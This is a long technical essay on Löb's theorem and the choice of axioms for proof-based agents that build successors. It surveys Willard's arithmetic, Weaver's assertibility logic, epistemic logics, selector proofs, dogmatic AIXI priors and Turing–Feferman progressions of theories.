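Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a further difficulty, because it continues unchanged unless it can prove that a rewrite is strictly better. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a proof in favor of any action, possibly the best one available. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than continuing unchanged.

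### Arithmetic without guaranteed multiplication

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the three derivability conditions and a sentence that refers to itself. A theory that lacks one of these may be able to prove its own consistency. Dan Willard found theories of arithmetic that do so because they cannot carry out the self-reference.

Willard's theories take subtraction and division as basic operations and define multiplication in terms of them. Such a theory can confirm that 15 is the product of 3 and 5, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. This matters for self-reference because joining two strings of symbols roughly multiplies their code numbers. The diagonal lemma makes a sentence that refers to itself by inserting a formula's code into the formula, which produces a longer formula with a much larger code. A theory that cannot prove that large products exist cannot show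 in general that the longer formula has a code.

Willard could then add the theory's own consistency as an axiom. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, the resulting theory is too. This does not contradict Gödel's second theorem, because the theory contains neither PA nor the much weaker Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction rule.

A parent that reasons in such a theory can prove that a successor with the same theory will never derive a contradiction. Designers can also add any true claim that something never happens, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent", to the theory's axioms without making them inconsistent.

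Using this knowledge is harder for the parent. Suppose the successor has proved that the furnace program never opens both valves. To conclude that this is true, the parent would argue that a violation would yield a refutation, which combined with the successor's proof would give a contradiction. But combining two proofs also multiplies their codes, so the parent cannot make this argument in general.

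The parent also loses the easy solution to the register example, in which the successor checks its two numbers by multiplying them, because Willard's theory cannot prove that multiplication finishes for every pair of numbers. An agent that designs other programs would constantly need facts like this one, so the theory seems too weak for a self-improving agent, even though it can prove its own consistency.

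### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency* keeps PA and all the ingredients of Löb's theorem but replaces "if T proves φ, then φ" with a weaker statement. Weaver calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. We write As(φ) for "φ is assertible". The main rules are:

- φ → As(φ).
- If As(φ → ψ) and As(φ), then As(ψ).
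- If As(φ(n)) for every number n, then As(for every n, φ(n)).

Weaver omits the rule As(φ) → φ because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications as valid at once, including any that relied on this rule. The logic also does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible.

A sentence L that means "L is not assertible" must be false, because if it were true, the first rule would make it assertible, which contradicts L. An agent that also had the rule As(L) → L could then infer that L is not assertible. But that is what L means, so L would also be true. Without the extra rule, the agent can conclude only that L is false, and no contradiction follows.

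Weaver adds an axiom that the system's other axioms are assertible. The system can then go through any of its own proofs line by line. The axioms are assertible, each inference leads from assertible lines to another assertible line, and so the last line is assertible too. In this way the system proves, for every φ at once,

□φ → As(φ)

It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent.

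An agent can use this if its designers allow it to act on As(φ) whenever it could act on φ. If an assistant with the same axioms reports that it has proved an action safe, the agent can infer that the action's safety is assertible and take the action without checking the proof. The rule also covers cases that counting boxes does not. If the agent knows only that "either φ, or φ is provable", it can infer As(φ). If it knows that φ(n) is provable for every n, it can infer that the general claim is assertible, although it may be unable to prove that claim.

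Weaver shows that the simpler approach of letting the agent ignore boxes altogether fails. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

The system is safe if the base theory is sound, because it then never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on. If it proved that G is assertible, agents that act on such proofs would all wait, and G would be false. So there is no such proof, and the agents press the button. A consistent base theory is not enough, because an agent that starts from PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent must also be willing to act on sentences that it can't itself affirm, since it can learn that "this action is safe" is assertible and still be unable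 to conclude that the action is safe.

Giving a second agent general permission to act is harder, because each agent adds a layer of As. If the second agent acts on As(goal), the first can show only As(As(goal)). Weaver therefore introduces an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent number i acts if it proves that its action leads to κᵢ layers of As around the goal. The first agent adds one layer to the second agent's κ₂ and gets κ₁, the number it needs to act. Every agent reasons in the same system, so the chain of agents can continue indefinitely.

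No whole numbers could satisfy all these equations, since they would have to decrease forever. But any finite selection of the equations has a solution, so adding them to ordinary arithmetic doesn't make it inconsistent. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He assumes that the safety result for the simpler system still holds for this one.

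But that assumption fails because of the rule for general claims. From the equations, the system can prove that κ₁ > 0, κ₁ > 1 and so on, and also that "κ₁ > n" is assertible for every n. The rule then makes it assertible that κ₁ is greater than every number, including κ₁ itself. So 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore so is every other sentence, with any number of nested A's. The agents could justify any action, like the agents whose rule defined an action as OK if they could prove it OK. Weaver's method therefore works for accepting another agent's reasoning but, in this form, fails for giving that agent permission to act.

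### Knowledge without self-knowledge

Logicians often describe an agent by what it knows or believes, without saying how it reasons. In the standard logic of knowledge, S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows what it knows and what it does not know. S4 drops the assumption that the agent knows what it does not know. The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction and that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

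 None of these logics survives self-reference. S4 and S5 fail at once, because they assume that everything known is true. KD45 takes a few more steps, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* sets out:

1. The agent never believes 0 = 1, by assumption.
2. So "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem, because its first half is false.
3. The agent believes all theorems, so it believes this one.
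4. By Löb's theorem for belief, the agent believes 0 = 1, which contradicts line 1.

Seth Ahrenbach, who wrote the paper, proposes two replacement logics. Both drop the assumption that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, and the same assumption about belief. That assumption is the counterpart of D3, the condition that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. Both logics keep the assumptions that whatever an agent knows is true, that it believes what it knows, and that it never believes a contradiction.

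The replacements differ in how they connect belief to knowledge. Under the stronger one, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. Under the weaker one, the agent may believe this but does not know it. Ahrenbach rejects the rule that an agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge, because that rule would bring back the counterpart of D3 for belief.

In theory, this gives a parent everything it needs. The parent knows that whatever its successor knows is true, which is step 3 of the parent's argument. The drawback is that the parent may know that the furnace is safe without knowing that it knows this.

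Dropping D3 does not protect the knowledge half of these logics from the Knower Paradox, an older puzzle that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes. It uses a sentence K that means "I do not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know K. This proves K, so K is a theorem. Both of Ahrenbach's logics assume that agents know all theorems, so the agent also knows K, which is a contradiction. The derivation does not use D3. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can understand self-referential sentences, so both logics are inconsistent for the agents they are meant to describe.

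This argument does not apply to the belief half, because beliefs can be false. A parent could use that half to believe that a successor's beliefs never contradict each other, though not that they are true. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA or a stronger theory cannot do even this, because D3 is then a fact about how proofs work, and the agent's designers cannot leave it out.

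## Which choices of base axioms affect safety and which are conventions

Mathematicians disagree about some of the axioms that a proof-based agent could start with, and some philosophers regard all of them as conventions. For an agent that builds successors, the choice matters only if it changes what the agent can prove about programs. If two sets of axioms give the same theorems about which programs halt and which never open both furnace valves, the agent can justify the same successors with either set, as long as its goals depend only on what programs do.

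### What consistency guarantees

If a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic proves that a program never produces a certain output, then the program never does, because the theory can refute every false claim of this kind. This holds even if some of the theory's axioms are speculative claims about infinite sets.

Halting claims lack this protection. If T proves that a search ends but the search runs forever, no finite record of the search contradicts T. T can also prove, for any given step, that the search has not ended by that step.

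Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA can lead an agent to approve a controller that never does its job. Suppose the agent must ensure that a furnace valve eventually closes, and it is evaluating a controller that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and closes the valve when it finds one. The agent can prove that the search will succeed, so it approves the controller. If PA is consistent, the search never ends and the valve stays open forever. After a year, the agent keeps waiting because a search that is still running doesn't contradict anything it believes.

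The axiom can also make the agent too cautious. A different controller opens both valves only if the search succeeds. This controller is harmless, but the agent rejects it because the agent can prove that the controller will open the valves. Herreshoff's agents, which believe that ZF is inconsistent, would make both mistakes about a search through proofs in ZF.

The agent gets nothing in return, because the axiom adds no never-claims to those that PA already proves. Suppose that PA with the axiom proves a never-claim N. Then:

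1. PA proves "if N is false, PA is consistent".
2. PA also proves "if N is false, PA proves that N is false", since a violation of N would have a finite record.
3. Now add "N is false" to PA. By lines 1 and 2, the new theory proves that PA is consistent and that PA already proves the added axiom. So it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the new theory is inconsistent, which means that PA proves N.

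Every reasonable base theory has a version with this flaw. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows this for any consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Testers cannot find the flaw by asking the agent whether particular numbers code proofs of 0 = 1 in T, because the agent answers correctly for every number.

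Deadlines remove much of the danger. "The valve closes by tick 1,000" can be checked by running the controller for 1,000 ticks, so a consistent theory never proves it when it is false. The time limit can also be a formula. "On input n, the program never runs for more than n² steps" is a never-claim, unlike "the program always finishes," so consistency is enough here too. Designers who trust only the consistency of their axioms can therefore require the agent to prove time limits. Otherwise they have to trust that T proves no false halting claims. If T proves none, its proofs that a program always finishes are also correct, because each one implies a halting claim for every input, such as "it finishes on input 7."

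### Comparing the choices

The continuum hypothesis is the statement that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both started with a universe of sets that satisfies ZFC and left its whole numbers unchanged. Gödel found a smaller universe inside the original where the hypothesis is true, and Cohen enlarged the original to make the hypothesis false.

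A parent that adds the continuum hypothesis to ZFC and a successor that adds its negation prove the same theorems about programs. Suppose ZFC plus the negation proves that a program always halts. Cohen's method can enlarge any universe that satisfies ZFC into one where the hypothesis is false. The program always halts in the larger universe, so it also does in the original, which has the same natural numbers. ZFC alone therefore proves that the program always halts. Gödel's method gives the same result for the hypothesis itself, and it also shows that the axiom of choice adds no theorems about programs to ZF.

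Large cardinal axioms can affect which controllers an agent approves. Fallenstein and Kumar's software assumed an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large set. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC alone cannot do. An agent using the stronger theory can therefore approve a controller that opens both valves only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC. Hamkins (2022) notes in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal is stronger still, because it proves the consistency of ZFC with arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals.

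The risk is that such an axiom contradicts the others. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom. Kenneth Kunen soon proved that it contradicts ZFC, so an agent that had added it to ZFC could have proved any rewrite safe.

Denying that inaccessible cardinals exist is harmless. In a universe that has them, we can remove the smallest one and everything above it. The remaining sets still satisfy ZFC and have the same whole numbers, so the denial adds no theorems about programs. Denying that an inaccessible cardinal is *consistent* with ZFC is different, because it amounts to claiming that a program searching for a contradiction would eventually halt, which is probably false.

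Constructive mathematicians reject the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. PA without this law is called Heyting arithmetic. It proves the same never-claims as PA, and the same claims that a program halts on every input. Logicians already knew this when Harvey Friedman gave a short proof of it in 1978. PA does prove some more complicated statements that Heyting arithmetic cannot, such as "every program either halts or runs forever". An agent that uses PA can therefore sometimes prove that one of two actions is good without being able to tell which. This seldom helps an agent that needs a proof about a particular action before taking it.

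| Choice | New theorems about programs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the axiom of choice to ZF | None | None for claims about programs |
| Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC | None | None for claims about programs |
| Denying that inaccessible cardinals exist | None | None for claims about programs |
| Adding excluded middle to Heyting arithmetic | No never-claims or "always halts" claims, but some more complicated ones | Proofs that some action is good without showing which |
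| Adding an inaccessible cardinal to ZFC | New never-claims, such as "ZFC is consistent" | If the axiom is contradictory, every rewrite is provably safe |
| Adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA | No never-claims, but false halting claims | Waiting forever and rejecting harmless programs |

### The description of a theory is also a choice

To reason about a successor's proofs, the parent needs a formula that describes them. Two formulas can describe the same theorems even when T can prove different things about each formula.

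One example is Rosser provability, which ignores a proof if a smaller number codes a proof of the negation. PA can prove its own "consistency" in this sense. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), some Rosser provability formulas satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3.

A parent could use such a formula to prove "my successor's theory is consistent", but the result would be nearly worthless. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck, in a post that Artemov (2019) answered in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that some inconsistent theories pass this test. For example, PA with the added axiom 1 + 1 = 3 proves both 0 = 1 and 0 ≠ 1. If the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code than any proof of 0 = 1, Rosser's definition excludes every proof of 0 = 1, and the parent would approve a successor that can prove anything.

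In 1960 Feferman got a similar result by changing the description of the axioms instead of the definition of a proof. He listed the axioms of PA in order and accepted an axiom only if it and all those before it were consistent together. PA proves that the accepted axioms are consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the last of these would have failed the test. If PA is consistent, every axiom passes, so the accepted axioms are exactly those of PA.

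The parent cannot use this description for an ordinary successor, whose code contains a plain list of PA's axioms. The parent would have to prove that all of these axioms pass the test, which amounts to proving PA consistent. A successor could not run the test itself either, because passing requires that something never happens, which no finite check can settle.

Descriptions can also make a harmless theory look dangerous. Hamkins credits Feferman with discovering that different descriptions of the same theory can have consistency statements of any strength. Suppose a successor's program lists the axioms of PA, but after the kth axiom it checks whether k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, and if so adds 0 = 1 to its axioms. If ZF is consistent, this successor has exactly the axioms of PA. Yet to prove the axioms consistent from this description, the parent would have to prove that ZF is consistent.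 A parent that reasons in PA+1 could approve a successor with a plain list of PA's axioms but not this one.

The choice of code numbers for formulas also matters. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) constructs strange numberings for which a theory proves its own "consistency" even though its provability formula satisfies all three derivability conditions. The paper also shows that Gödel's theorem still holds for a natural class of numberings, which excludes these.

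A parent has less freedom than a logician in choosing how to describe proofs, because its successor is a particular program. The parent should describe the proofs that this program will accept, using the tests the program actually runs. If designers choose a different description to make a proof succeed, they still face the difficulty of showing that the description fits the program.

### Proving consistency one case at a time

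The logician Sergei Artemov thinks the usual consistency formula describes consistency poorly. It covers everything PA's axioms allow as a number, including the extra elements of nonstandard models, but only an ordinary number can code a real proof. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he therefore treats the consistency of PA as an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

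PA proves each of these separately, provided it is consistent. Artemov wants a single finite argument that covers them all, which he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program that produces a proof in PA for each number n, and one proof in PA that the program always succeeds. Given a number that codes a list of formulas obeying the rules of proof, Artemov's program works as follows:

1. It finds a limit on how complicated the formulas in the list are.
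2. It writes down a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit, as PA can for any fixed limit.
3. It proves that the axioms in the list are true by this definition and that each rule leads from true formulas to true ones.
4. Since 0 = 1 is false by the same definition, it cannot be in the list.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) concludes that PA proves its own consistency in the sense that matters, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it shows that consistency is unprovable. Grobner extends the method to ZF and many stronger theories. For these theories, the program picks out the finitely many axioms used in a proof and relies on the fact that the theory can prove any finite set of its own axioms consistent.

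Other logicians disagree about how much this achieves. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) accepts an earlier version as a finitary consistency proof that partly vindicates David Hilbert's program of securing mathematics by elementary means. *Forward*, a post in the 2019 mailing-list discussion, objects that people had long known about this option, but that it had not caught on because many of them do not regard an infinite family of proofs as a single finitary proof.

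Heck's objection is more serious for agents. For every theory T that contains basic arithmetic, weak arithmetic proves that T proves each statement in its own consistency series, even when T is PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom. If a number codes a proof of 0 = 1, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number codes no such proof. Artemov replied that Heck had misread him, since he had himself rejected this notion of a consistency proof as inadequate. In his 2026 paper, he requires the formal proof to come from a sound informal argument, such as the one about truth above, which rules out programs that exploit a contradiction. He adds that Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgment about which formulas express consistency. This is a fair reply to philosophers, but a proof checker can test only the formal proof, and an inconsistent theory can pass that test.

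What an agent could gain from selector proofs follows from a result in Gadsby (2025), *Properties of Selector Proofs*. Let F(n) be a statement that a computer can check for each n, such as "the valves are not both open at tick n". PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA proves

if PA is consistent, then F(n) for every n

The selector proof follows from this statement by an argument in PA about an arbitrary n. If F(n) is true, PA can prove it by calculation. If F(n) is false, the statement implies that PA is inconsistent, so PA proves F(n) anyway. Conversely, if PA is consistent and proves F(n), then F(n) is true. When F(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", the statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent".

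Suppose an agent may act on a selector proof that an action never causes harm. Its successor reasons in PA and acts only on ordinary proofs of such claims. The parent can prove that if PA is consistent, the successor never causes harm, so the parent has a selector proof and can build the successor. A parent that acts only on ordinary proofs could not build it.

A grandparent must also be able to approve the parent. By Gadsby's result, an agent that acts on selector proofs accepts every never-claim that follows from PA together with "PA is consistent". To approve such an agent, the grandparent would need a selector proof that this stronger theory is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed that PA has no such proof. So selector proofs give the agent about one more generation, much as a rule that accepts "provably provable" actions does.

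Artemov's more optimistic conclusion applies when someone already has a proof to examine. For any particular number p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". A parent that follows the Vingean principle, however, has to approve its successor before either knows which proofs the successor will find.

### What the philosophical positions imply

Philosophers disagree about whether mathematical axioms can be true or false, and their views have implications for the claim "this successor never opens both valves".

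Rudolf Carnap's principle of tolerance, from *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), allows people to adopt any logical and mathematical rules they state clearly. On this view, the choice is practical, and there is no further question of which rules are correct. This suits the continuum hypothesis well. But the claim about the valves is partly about a machine, and a convention should not lead to false predictions about machines. In drafts he never published, Gödel objected that we can know a convention won't do this only if we know that its rules are consistent. Someone who accepts tolerance therefore needs as much assurance of consistency as anyone else.

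Requiring axioms to be consistent still allows "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, since no observation contradicts it. Carnap could reject it as impractical because it leads agents to wait forever for a search to find a contradiction in PA, but that reason persuades only someone who already believes the search never ends.

Jared Warren defends a stronger conventionalism in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020). In his view, the rules that speakers follow make their mathematical sentences true. If so, an agent with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" presumably speaks truly in its own language when it concludes that the search ends, but "ends" means something different there. Its designers care whether the search ends in their own sense of the word. If the agent's theory is consistent, they can safely accept its claims that something never happens, because its "never" covers every step a real machine could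 take, but they cannot safely accept its claims that a computation halts.

Warren thinks that ordinary arithmetic is determinate, so that every statement about whole numbers is either true or false. He argues that people can follow a rule with infinitely many premises: from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, infer that φ is true of every number. This rule would let the agent refute the bad axiom, since the agent proves for each number that it does not code a contradiction in PA, but no proof checker can process infinitely many premises.

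In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), Hamkins argues that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. An agent could work in either kind. Hamkins extends the idea to arithmetic, since the numbers of one universe may look nonstandard from another. If the axioms don't settle whether the successor ever opens both valves, the answer might then differ between universes. But all the universes agree about what happens at step 5,000 and at any other step the furnace will reach, so there is no danger if both valves open only after a nonstandard number of steps.

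Many mathematicians believe that every statement of arithmetic is either true or false, whether or not anyone can follow infinite rules. On this view, the claim about the valves is true or false even if no accepted axiom settles it, and an axiom that implies the wrong answer is a mistake. One can believe this and still doubt that every question about sets has an answer. Feferman, for example, thought the idea of the whole numbers was clear enough but the continuum hypothesis was not a definite problem. Hartry Field has suggested that physics could fix what "finite" means if time goes on forever and any two moments are a finite number of seconds apart. His suggestion fits this case well because the steps of a real search are physical events.

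For never-claims, designers still need to find axioms they can trust to be consistent, whichever of these positions they hold. The view that arithmetic is determinate offers the simplest explanation of why the waiting agent is wrong about halting claims.

### The same problem with probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities also starts with a choice that evidence may never correct. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a program could generate and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, switching languages changes the limit on its number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no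 comparable guarantee.

A suitable choice of programming language can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as predicting only every third digit of a sequence correctly. In this language, a short program describes an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it departs from it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives this environment a probability of about 0.99. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.01, even if every other environment would reward it perfectly. The digit policy earns about 0.33, so the agent follows it, although guessing at random would earn 0.5 if departures weren't punished.

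The agent never discovers its mistake because, as long as it follows the policy, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the normal one. Similarly, the agent that waits for a proof of 0 = 1 sees nothing that contradicts its false belief.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. For agents with a fixed lifetime, they also construct a language that scrambles the connection between actions and their results until the lifetime ends, so that all actions look equally good.

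Requiring short translations to and from some standard language may not exclude such languages. In the example above, running standard programs in the bad language takes only about seven extra bits, and translating the other way mostly requires describing the policy, which can be simple. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural one by asking how easily languages simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

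Exploration helps more, because an agent that sometimes departs from what it thinks best can learn that the threatened punishment is not real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike and Hutter warn that exploration can be dangerous. One agent that explores enough to overcome any choice of language has to take actions it expects to be extremely bad, so it will also find any punishments that are real and permanent.

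Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a case that exploration cannot fix, involving AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl follows a program's advice only after proving that the program never overstates the expected reward. Leike constructs a machine for running these programs that spends k steps looking for a contradiction in PA before producing the kth output. If it finds one, it reports an expected reward of 2, although the maximum is 1. Otherwise it runs the program normally.

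If PA is consistent, this machine's search for a contradiction in PA always fails, so the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But an AIXItl agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that the search always fails, so it can never verify any program, however much time it has. An agent that reasons in ZF could prove this, because ZF proves that PA is consistent, but a machine that searches for contradictions in ZF would leave that agent unable to verify any program.

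## When an agent may move to stronger or different axioms

Designers could forbid any change of axioms. They would give the first agent a theory T and a proof checker for T, and every agent in the line would follow two rules: act only on proofs that this checker accepts, and build only agents that follow both rules. A parent can confirm that its successor follows the rules by reading the successor's code, as with the split rule for internal and external actions, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

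If every successor must keep the original theory T, descendants can improve everything except their logic. If T is PA, no descendant would ever approve a harmless controller that opens both furnace valves only if it finds a contradiction in PA. Starting with ZFC would create the same problem for a controller that searches for contradictions in ZFC. The policy also makes mistakes in the axioms permanent. If the designers had chosen Reinhardt's axiom before Kunen refuted it, every later agent would have kept an inconsistent theory, which proves any rewrite safe.

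A long line of agents therefore needs a rule for changing axioms. One natural rule lets an agent that relies on T add the statement that T is consistent, or that it is sound. Each successor would then use a stronger theory than its parent, which reverses the ladder of theories.

### Turing's sequences

Logicians studied how to move to successively stronger axioms long before anyone applied the idea to agents. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1939) observed that Gödel's theorem shows that every system of logic is incomplete but also indicates how to obtain a more complete one. Repeating this step gives an endless sequence of systems, which continues through the ordinals ω and ω+1. Turing asked whether every problem of a certain kind can be solved in some system in the sequence.

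Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity, the skill of finding and arranging proofs, and intuition, the ability to judge without proof that something is correct. A machine can replace ingenuity by trying every possible proof. Turing hoped to confine intuition to one clearly marked kind of step, the judgment that a given expression describes an ordinal.

Adding "the theory at ω is consistent" requires a description of that theory's axioms, such as a program that lists them. Such a description of the path up to an ordinal is called a notation, and one ordinal has many notations. Turing proved that for every true never-claim, some notation for ω+1 leads to a theory that proves it.

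At first this looks like exactly what a safety-minded agent needs. If the furnace program never opens both valves, a proof of this is waiting just above the finite rungs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives a short version of Turing's argument, which shows where the proof comes from. Someone writes a program that lists theories one by one. Before listing entry n, it runs the furnace program for n steps:

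- If both valves have not opened together, entry n is the theory on rung n.
- If they have, entry n is a theory called U+1.

U is the theory that combines all the entries on the list, and U+1 is U with the added axiom "U is consistent". The definition is circular, but a program can refer to its own code, just as a sentence can refer to itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the valves open together at step 5,000. Then U+1 is on the list, so U contains U+1.
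2. So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves "if U is consistent, the valves never open together".
4. U+1 has "U is consistent" as an axiom, so U+1 proves that the valves never open together.

If the furnace program is safe, the list contains exactly the finite rungs, and U+1 is a legitimate theory for ω+1. But the proof does not use the consistency statements on those rungs, and one must already know that the furnace program is safe to know that the list is legitimate. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". It showed that one could prove Fermat's last theorem this way if it was true, but only by assuming it in the choice of notation.

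The theorem gives an agent reason to be wary of notations from an untrusted proposer, who could use them to supply a "proof" of any never-claim, true or false. If the valves do open together at step 5,000, for example, U+1 is inconsistent, so it still proves that they never do.

Turing also considered measuring the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal needed to prove it. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) points out that his own result shows that this fails, because a theory at ω+1 with the right notation can prove the consistency of theories at much larger ordinals. Turing showed that, for almost any reasonable way of writing ordinals, a sequence cannot both prove everything and depend only on the ordinals themselves. Allowing only notations below some fixed one restores the measure, but then a single system contains everything the sequence can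 prove, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system.

### Feferman's stronger sequences

Turing was wrong to conjecture that his method would also reach every true "always finishes" claim. Suppose each step adds the soundness schema with a separate sentence □φ → φ for each φ. If the old theory proves φ, the new sentence adds nothing. If it doesn't, "the old theory never proves φ" is a true never-claim that implies the new sentence. So however far the sequence goes, everything it proves also follows from T plus the true never-claims. For example, a sequence starting from PA never proves Goodstein's theorem.

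In 1962 Feferman showed that iterating the uniform form of the schema yields every true statement of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler proofs and find how far the iteration must go. With a suitable computer-generated ordering, ω+1 is enough to obtain every true claim that a program's answer always eventually stops changing.

Their main proof turns a statement φ into an ordering of attempts to build a counterexample. An infinite descent through the ordering would yield a complete counterexample, so the ordering has no infinite descent exactly when φ is true. Repeated uniform reflection along this ordering then proves φ. Again, anyone who wants to confirm that the ordering has no infinite descent must first establish φ.

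In practice, the problem disappears with the notations mathematicians ordinarily use. Pakhomov and colleagues note that the length of the climb then does reflect a theory's strength. But nobody has a definition of "natural notation" precise enough for a proof checker to apply. According to *Consistency of formal systems*, a 2003 mailing-list post, Feferman and Clifford Spector also showed that one can follow a path through all the ordinals that have notations and still miss some true never-claims.

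### Proving that the next step is legitimate

Georg Kreisel proposed a stricter rule, under which a reasoner may adopt the theory for a notation only after proving, in a theory it already accepts, that the notation describes an ordinal. This rule blocks Turing's trick because the agent would have to prove the furnace program safe before it could use the notation.

Kreisel wanted to describe what follows from predicativism, the view that sets must be built up from the whole numbers. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently calculated how far a reasoner who accepts this view can get. The reasoner can reach every ordinal in a sequence γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, each vastly larger than the one before, but it can't reach the sequence's limit, Γ₀.

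Weaver (2005), in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, argues that no reasonable person would stop there. If we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some collection, the actor should be able to see this too, and then also assert that the collection is consistent. Here, the proof that leads from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same for every n, so someone who understands induction should conclude that all of these proofs are legitimate, which is enough to reach Γ₀.

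Kreisel answered that each extension is acceptable to a predicativist but the general principle is not, because it mentions predicative proof, a concept that predicative mathematics lacks. Weaver replies that each individual extension relies on that concept just as much. He also thinks Kreisel's rule leaves a gap in every step. A proof that a notation is legitimate shows that induction along it works for sets, but concluding that the corresponding theory is sound requires induction for the property "everything this theory proves is true", which the language cannot express.

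Weaver considers whether the actor could see that it would accept a proof of each statement and yet be unable to accept them all, but he finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would lead to this. A proof-based agent is in exactly this position. Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, can prove that every instance of Goodstein's theorem has a proof in PA, but it cannot prove the theorem itself. Weaver's argument is persuasive about what a person ought to accept, but a program can follow a rule without being able to prove that the rule is sound.

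Any mechanical rule for adopting axioms has a further limit. A program could list every theorem that any agent in the line would prove under the rule. If these theorems are consistent together, they form a single theory, and no descendant can prove that theory's consistency. Adopting axioms by a mechanical rule therefore amounts to fixing a larger theory at the start. To avoid this limit, the designers would have to use input that no program supplies, such as their own later judgments about axioms, a role Turing assigned to intuition.

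### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

A designer who has given an agent the theory T presumably believes that T is sound, so it seems odd to withhold that belief from the agent. Philosophers discuss a similar idea about people, which Walter Dean called the implicit commitment thesis in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015). It holds that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove. Feferman had earlier said that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the old axioms.

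Dean objected that some people accept a theory because they think it marks the limit of legitimate reasoning. William Tait identified the reasoning that requires no infinite totalities with a theory weaker than PA, and Daniel Isaacson gave PA a comparable role for truths about numbers. Edward Nelson accepted only systems too weak to prove that exponentiation always gives a result. If any of these positions is reasonable, one can apparently accept T and decline to say that T is sound. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* suggests as a compromise that everyone who accepts T must also accept a fixed core of minimal soundness requirements. On this account, even Tait, Isaacson and Nelson could accept the core.

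Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, defend the thesis. They derive the uniform schema from two principles that look much weaker:

- **Invariance.** Suppose weak arithmetic can verify a simple procedure that turns every proof in T′ into a proof in T. Then accepting T brings all the commitments of T′.
- **Reflection.** Suppose weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then accepting T commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

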